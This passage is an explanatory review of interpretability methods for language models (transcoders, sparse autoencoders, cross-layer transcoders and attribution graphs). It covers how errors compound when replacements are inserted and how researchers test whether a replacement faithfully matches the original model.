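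Suppose a matrix doubles the first coordinate and triples the second, with one piece for each. For the input (1, 0), the replacement uses only the first piece. If an earlier error shifts the input to (1.1, 0), this piece returns 2.2 in the first coordinate, as the full matrix would. If the error shifts the input to (1, 0.1), the full matrix returns 0.3 in the second coordinate, but the replacement returns 0. The replacement therefore either responds to the error as the original does or doesn't respond to it, whereas a transcoder can respond in an entirely different way.

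The comparison also gives VPD an advantage over the transcoders. The network that selects VPD's pieces takes the original model's activations as input, so an earlier error need not affect the selection, whereas a transcoder's encoder must select features from activations that earlier errors have shifted. The selecting network also uses the whole text, including later tokens, and its listed dimensions amount to about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the original model has.

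The stability comes with lower accuracy. With 16 features per token, transcoders trained together on clean inputs reached 0.23 under their own protocol, against about 0.42 for VPD. The researchers regard the lower accuracy as an expected result of not compensating.

Stability across three protocols also doesn't guarantee stability in the worst case. In another test, an optimiser searched for the most harmful way to leave supposedly unneeded pieces partly switched on. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of this search and 25 after 160 steps.

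### Subtracting what an earlier layer predicts

Another approach makes the shifted input look more like the clean one. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, start from the observation that much of the residual stream at one layer is predictable from an earlier layer. They choose several layers and fit a linear map with a constant term from each to the next:

h_next ≈ A h_prev + c

The SAE at the later layer then learns to reconstruct only the remainder, r = h_next − A h_prev − c. Each SAE trains separately, so none can learn to correct another's errors.

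When the SAEs run together, the method predicts the later activation from the previous reconstruction instead of the original activation. Suppose that reconstruction contains an error d, which the model's layers in between turn into approximately J d. The later SAE then receives

h_next + J d − A(h_prev + d) − c = r + (J − A) d

An ordinary SAE would receive h_next + J d. If A is close to J, most of the shift disappears from the new SAE's input. For example, suppose the earlier activation is 10 and the later one is 11, with A = J = 1 and c = 0. An error of 0.5 in the earlier activation raises the later one to 11.5 and the prediction to 10.5, so the new SAE receives 1, the same as it would without the error.

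The method then adds the prediction back and writes 10.5 + 1 = 11.5 to the stream. The inherited error remains, but it has not caused a second one. How well this works depends on A, which describes how natural activations at the two layers vary together. An error may affect the later layer differently from what A predicts.

Poduval and colleagues tested the method on the language model Pythia-1.4B, replacing the stream at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18. Each SAE had 65,536 features and could use 40, 80, 160 or 320 of them per token. The ordinary SAEs explained more variance at every setting, 82% to 90% compared with 78% to 86% for the new ones. With errors passed on, the ordinary SAEs also gave lower cross-entropy at 40 and 80 features, but the new SAEs did better at 160 and 320. The remainder apparently needs a fairly large number of features before the method improves cross-entropy.

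The new SAEs did better than ordinary SAEs in every case on Gemma 2 9B, with 160 features per token and four to seven layers replaced. When errors carried over to later layers, cross-entropy rose by 0.74 to 1.09 with the new SAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones.

On clean inputs, the rise for the new SAEs was only 0.026 to 0.058. This protocol is a much easier test for SAEs on the residual stream than for transcoders, because a transcoder adds its output to the stream while an SAE overwrites the stream. If ordinary SAEs at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 all receive clean inputs, the last one erases the effects of the first three, and the result is the same as replacing layer 18 alone. With the new SAEs, earlier reconstructions still enter through the predictions, but the model's own layers do not amplify the errors. The low figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the replacements work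 together.

### When joint damage is smaller than the sum

Poduval and colleagues also measured whether the damage from single layers adds up. If Δ_S is the rise in cross-entropy from replacing a set of layers S with errors passed on, their overinteraction is

OI(S) = Δ_S − sum of Δ_l over the layers l in S

where Δ_l is the rise from replacing layer l alone. If four replacements cost 0.1 each and 0.3 together, the overinteraction is −0.1.

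For the ordinary SAEs in Pythia, overinteraction was strongly negative, especially with few features per token. This means that replacing all four layers together did much less harm than the four separate tests would suggest. With the new SAEs, overinteraction was much closer to zero at 80 or more features per token. A value near zero means that the damage is predictable from the separate tests, but not necessarily small. At 80 features, the new SAEs performed no better than the ordinary ones.

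The parameter decomposition in the small language model shows a similar effect. Replacing one MLP degraded the model by at least 0.32 on average, so four would add up to at least 1.28, but replacing all four degraded it by at most about 0.42. Small, independent errors would not produce the decomposition's equal scores under the three protocols, because they would make the single-layer score about a quarter of the joint one.

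These results are consistent with the bounds from Lipschitz constants, which are upper limits on activation errors. But they are evidence against using the bounds to predict actual errors, and against any rule that errors from several layers must multiply or even add up.

Neither set of measurements establishes why the joint damage is so small, but one plausible explanation is that the SAEs lose the same information. Suppose losing a feature raises cross-entropy by 0.2 and all four SAEs fail to represent it. Each single-layer test would include this increase, for a total of 0.8, but using all four SAEs together would add only 0.2 because the feature can be lost only once. This would fit the results for the new SAEs, which don't have to represent what an earlier layer already predicts and should therefore share fewer omissions.

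Cross-entropy may also level off, since further damage should raise it less once a model has lost most of its ability to predict text. That would fit the stronger effect with few features, where each reconstruction is worse. The original layers between the SAEs may also partly correct the errors, as in quantized models. Replacing every subset of the four layers would help distinguish these explanations. For instance, if the SAEs omit the same information, adding a second one should raise cross-entropy only slightly, even when the first has done little damage.

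Negative overinteraction does not make it safe to insert many SAEs. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, inserted ready-made SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B, each with 131,072 features and about 50 active per token. Cross-entropy was 3.55 with three SAEs, 7.83 with seven and almost 10 with five, which is worse than predicting every token from its overall frequency in text. The seven SAEs were at mostly different layers from the five and did less harm, so the damage doesn't depend only on the number of replacements.

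### Clean or shifted inputs in training

Transcoders trained separately on clean inputs are trained to match their MLPs' outputs, but not on the shifted inputs that earlier replacements produce. Training them together, with errors passed on to later layers, lowers the whole model's loss, but it can hide layers that no longer do what the originals did. Someone who reads a circuit off such a layer might think that a correction of another transcoder's error is part of the original model's computation.

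One remedy is to penalise departures from both the original stream and the original output. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small that raised cross-entropy by similar amounts.

| Training loss, besides sparsity | Features per token | Rise in cross-entropy | Error at later layers |
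|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction at layer 6 | 69 | 0.145 | Small |
| KL divergence of the output | 28 | 0.144 | Much larger |
| KL divergence and squared error at all later layers | 37 | 0.125 | Close to the first SAE's |

The second SAE matched the output with the fewest features, but the activations in the later layers differed from the original model's. The third loss adds the squared accumulated error, averaged over those layers. This extra term brought the activations back in line with the original model's, with only nine more features per token.

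Braun and colleagues inserted one SAE at a time. With many replacements, the same penalty should also keep shifted inputs closer to clean ones. A later transcoder could still correct an earlier one, but the penalty would also train the earlier one to reduce its own error. In the example with two transcoders, the penalty would still apply to the first transcoder's error of 0.1 after layer 1, even if the second cancelled it perfectly.

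Chen, Engels and Tegmark instead adapted the model to its SAEs. They left the SAEs unchanged and trained small additions to the model's weight matrices to reduce the KL divergence from the original output. Cross-entropy fell from 3.55 to 2.45 with three SAEs and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. In a separate check, the activations after the SAE also moved slightly closer to the original model's, so lowering the output divergence doesn't have to move the activations further from the original. Any circuit found this way belongs to the altered model, which they acknowledge may be unacceptable for some purposes.

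The test protocols can help to detect compensation after training. For example, Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neurons already capture the structure that matters for replacement, but the linear corrections could instead be cancelling one another's errors. Their conclusion would be favoured if each correction still worked well with only its own layer replaced, while compensation would be the better explanation if the corrections worked only together.

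The choice between clean and shifted inputs also depends on the transcoder's training target. The transcoder could be trained on shifted inputs to match the original MLP's outputs on those same inputs. This loss measures the local error in the shifted-input form of the recurrence, so training on it would prepare the transcoder for shifts without rewarding it for correcting other layers' errors. It could also reduce the local error bounds in the layer-by-layer proof. However, the training data would have to change whenever an earlier replacement changed, and the transcoder would use some of its features to represent inputs that the original model never produces.

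Such training might also look unsuccessful. In the two-transcoder example, it would select the faithful copy, which has the largest final error of the three versions whenever both layers are replaced. Researchers who compared the versions only by the full replacement model's output would reject the faithful copy, even though it computes what the original layer computes.

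## Adding the errors back and testing with perturbations

Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built two kinds of replacement model from the same cross-layer transcoders. The full replacement model lets errors propagate from layer to layer. The local replacement model adds the errors back, so it reproduces the original model's output exactly, but only on one prompt. Because adding the errors back guarantees this match, researchers need another way to test whether the local model works like the original.

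### Full replacement of an 18-layer model

The largest CLT for Anthropic's 18-layer test model has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active per token. On clean inputs, its normalised squared error averaged about 11.5% across the layers, so a typical error was roughly a third as long as the MLP output. When this CLT replaced every MLP, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The match rate was lower with smaller CLTs and with per-layer transcoders.

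Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts at random from a public text collection, but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This removes easy tokens, on which the two models would probably agree more often, and tokens the original got wrong, where its top candidates are often so close that a small error can change their order. The 50% agreement therefore doesn't estimate agreement on ordinary text. But since the original model was right on every prompt, the replacement model was wrong on half of them.

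Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a token accuracy of 59% for a CLT with 589,824 features in GPT-2 small. The networks and texts differ, so this doesn't show which CLT is better.

### A model that is exact on one prompt

A researcher who wants to explain a particular prediction can't use a model that often makes a different one. To build a local replacement model, one first runs the original model on the prompt and records its attention patterns, the numbers by which normalisation divides each vector, and the CLT's error at every layer and token. The local replacement model reuses the recorded patterns and divisors. In place of each MLP's output, it uses

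ŷ_l + c_l, with c_l = y_l − ŷ_l as recorded on the prompt

Here y_l is the original MLP's output and ŷ_l is the CLT's. The correction c_l stays constant even if someone later changes the input.

On the recorded prompt, the first MLP's replacement returns ŷ_1 + (y_1 − ŷ_1) = y_1, which is what the MLP would return. The next layer therefore receives the same input as in the original network, so its correction is exact too. By induction, every activation and the final output match the original network's.

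This proof works for any CLT, however inaccurate. Suppose an MLP triples its input and the prompt gives it an input of 1. The table compares three transcoders after the correction.

| Transcoder returns | Recorded error | Corrected output at 1 | Corrected output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 times its input | 0.1 | 3 | 3.29 |
| Its input | 2 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Always 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The MLP itself, for comparison | 0 | 3 | 3.3 |

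All three transcoders agree with the MLP at an input of 1, even the one that ignores its input. Agreement on the recorded prompt is therefore no evidence that a transcoder computes what the MLP computes. Similarly, a programmer could make any faulty program print the right answer for one input by adding the difference to its result. The transcoders differ from each other only when the input changes.

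Later studies use the same construction. *DifFRACT* makes three such substitutions in an image generator, none of which changes the output on the recorded input. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) apply the construction to a protein model in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*.

The local replacement model is useful because it makes the connections between features linear. With attention patterns and divisors fixed, a feature's score is an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt tokens and the recorded errors. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges between nodes.

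### Error nodes and graph scores

Each recorded error has its own node in the graph, as Dunefsky and colleagues had already suggested for transcoder circuits. An error node contributes to later nodes but receives nothing from earlier ones, so nobody can trace the computation back through it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks for malware in deliberately garbled spelling and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words are error nodes, so the graph can't show what triggered the refusal.

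Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both are easiest to understand in terms of a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards. At each node, the walk follows an incoming edge with probability proportional to the absolute value of that edge's contribution. It stops when it reaches a token or an error node.

- Replacement score: the probability that the walk ends at a token.
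- Completeness score: the probability that a step doesn't lead to an error node, averaged over the nodes in proportion to their influence on the output.

If this probability is 0.8 at every node, the completeness score is 0.8. But a walk that takes three steps to reach a token has a probability of 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 of avoiding all error nodes.

Ameisen and colleagues compare graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone":

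| | Cross-layer transcoder | Per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

CLTs also had higher average scores on a larger set of prompts. The completeness scores in the table are almost equal, so most of the gap in the replacement scores probably comes from path length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Raising the completeness scores to these powers gives rough estimates of 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores.

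Shorter paths make a graph easier to read, but a CLT can shorten a path by skipping a step that the original model performs. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph had a path through seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which the CLT merged into features at layer 1. The per-layer features for Copenhagen and Denmark also reinforced each other from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the original model also reinforces them this way, the CLT's graph is unfaithful. A CLT can therefore have a higher replacement score and still give a less faithful circuit.

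The scores also don't follow reconstruction error closely. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the language model Qwen3-8B using four methods of choosing the active features. Their own method selects the strongest features across all layers together.

| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
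| TopK across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK across layers and a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |

JumpReLU had the largest unexplained variance but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which gives the graph more paths that avoid error nodes.

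Ranking replacements by output divergence can give yet another order. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, at the same number of active features, graphs built from pruned neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders, even though the neurons, with their linear corrections, had lower KL divergence.

Both scores depend only on the contributions recorded on one prompt. They don't measure how the CLT's error would change with a different input.

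### Perturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues therefore change an activation in both models and compare the responses. A model's response at a later layer is its activation after the change minus its activation without it. The recorded errors are the same in both runs of the local replacement model, so they cancel. If h is the clean input to a layer and d the perturbation, the responses of the two layer maps differ by

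[ĝ_l(h + d) − ĝ_l(h)] − [g_l(h + d) − g_l(h)]

This rearranges to the replacement's error on the shifted input minus its error on the clean one. It is the term missing from the invalid bound that combined a clean local error with the original layer's Lipschitz constant, such as the 0.5 in the earlier two-layer example.

The researchers perturbed one token at a time by shifting it along the direction that a feature reads, shifting it along a random direction, or changing the activation of an earlier feature. They consider the last method the most realistic. The original model may hardly use a random direction, and the replacement model is especially sensitive to the directions its features read.

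One layer after the perturbation, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A model that didn't respond would have an error of 1. Two responses of equal length with a cosine of 0.8 have an error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the figures are consistent with a response of the right length in a somewhat wrong direction.

The discrepancy compounded over later layers, much more in size than in direction. The squared error is very sensitive to size. If the cosine stayed at 0.8 but the replacement's response became ten times too large, the error would rise from 0.4 to 10² − 2 × 10 × 0.8 + 1 = 85.

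CLTs with larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction errors and matched the original model's top token more often, but their responses to changed inputs were slightly worse in direction and considerably worse in size. Choosing between the CLTs by local error on clean inputs would therefore have favored one that responded less accurately to changed inputs.

Per-layer transcoders had similar cosines. Their squared error was lower one layer after the perturbation, but it grew slightly faster over later layers in the largest transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the CLT's direct connections to later layers help by shortening the paths along which errors accumulate.

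They suspect that the fixed divisors cause the errors in size. Normalisation in the original model divides by the current length of the stream, which limits the effect of a large perturbation, but the local replacement model keeps dividing by the length recorded on the prompt. Suppose the stream is (10, 0), normalisation scales it to length 1, and a perturbation changes the second coordinate. The table shows that coordinate after normalisation.

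| Size of the perturbation | Current length | Recorded length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10 |

A small perturbation has almost the same effect whether the model uses the recorded length or recalculates it, but a large one can keep growing from layer to layer with the recorded length. If this explanation is right, part of the discrepancy comes from dividing by the recorded length and not from the CLT. The full replacement model recalculates the length, so it would not have that part of the discrepancy.

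The test also holds the attention patterns fixed in both models, so it can't detect a perturbation that makes the original model attend to different words.

### Interventions in the original model

Targeted interventions gave better results. In these tests, the researchers use the graph to predict what a feature does, change that feature's contribution in the original model, and check the effect. For example, the graph for "36+59=" in the larger model Claude 3.5 Haiku showed separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. The pattern was imperfect, since suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

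In a broader test on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs, one at a time. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of the removal. A rank correlation compares the order of the effects, not their sizes, and this comparison also ignored their signs.

The researchers acknowledge that the compounding discrepancies seem at odds with these successes, and suspect that a combination of factors explains this. The interventions are an easier test in several ways. The original model's layers carry the effect forward after the changed layers, so errors in the CLT's response can't compound there. The researchers usually changed whole groups of related features and checked whether the effects had the right direction. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

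With attention patterns fixed, changing a feature must change the features it feeds directly in nearly the way the graph predicts, because the effect and the prediction follow from the same weights. So if the graph shows that A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word, only the effects of changing A on C and the word really test the graph. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation very coarse. Their predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change and much worse many layers later.

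The interventions are good evidence that particular features have roughly the roles shown in the graph. But they don't show that the CLT could replace the MLPs, because the original model does most of the computation in these experiments.

The same is true of *DifFRACT*. When its researchers change a feature in the image generator, a transcoder replaces only the MLP that contains the feature. The rest of the model runs unchanged, including the 41 of its 57 blocks that the graphs don't cover. The researchers did guard against choosing only the successes by keeping graphs that suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. People who didn't know which images had been altered judged ten of the experiments.

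Goodfire tested the method on a mechanism that researchers already partly understood. Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to continue with a number above 11. Earlier research had found neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. The CLT's most influential feature for the answer "18" also promotes large numbers, but with little regard to the starting year, so it can promote 62 even when the starting year is 1790. Other features did depend on the starting year, one of them only for years from 1706 to 1714. Goodfire notes that it measured each feature alone, while features act together in the model. The CLT found relevant features, but they divide the task differently from the neurons.

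### Proteins and newer language models

Tsui and colleagues trained a CLT on a small version of ESM2, a model that predicts missing amino acids in proteins. It has six layers and 8 million parameters. They report that the replacement recovers 82% to 89% of the original's performance, but this figure depends on help from the original model. They tested three versions:

| Version | What the original model supplies | Performance |
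|---|---|---|
| Direct | The input to every MLP | Highest |
| Sequential | The output of every attention layer | 82% to 89% of the original's |
| Full | Only the starting vectors | Much lower |

The 89% is for recognising protein families, where the score fell from 0.92 to 0.82. Per-layer transcoders scored only 0.50 in the same sequential version. The 82% is for predicting the effects of mutations, where the correlation with laboratory measurements fell from 0.50 to 0.41.

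The transcoder's own errors pass through the stream in both the sequential and the full version, which differ only in whether attention also responds to those errors. The large gap between the two versions suggests that much of the damage passes through attention, even in a network with only six layers. A perturbation test with fixed attention patterns would miss at least part of this damage.

Performance on a task is also a weaker standard than equivalence. For protein families on which ESM2 scored below 0.5, the sequential replacement scored 0.40 against the original's 0.39, and smaller circuits taken from the replacement reached 0.43. Tsui and colleagues suggest that the sparse features filter out noise. The gain could also have arisen by chance, because the families were selected for the original's low scores. In either case, the higher score means the replacement computes something different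 from the original.

For newer and larger language models, the evidence comes mainly from graphs with the errors added back. The CLT for Qwen3-8B, for example, has graph scores about as high as Anthropic's, although it leaves more than twice as much variance unexplained. In layers 15 to 19, around 40% of the variance is unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues also trained and evaluated the CLT without tokens that have extremely long activations, almost all of which are the first token of a text. A full replacement model would have to process these tokens too.

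All these models keep the original attention layers. The sparse approximations of the chess network and the parameter decomposition described earlier also cover attention, so they could help explain why a model attends to one word and not another. A graph with fixed attention patterns can't do this. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". Their graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads the model to predict "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because the word "Aunt" came before it.
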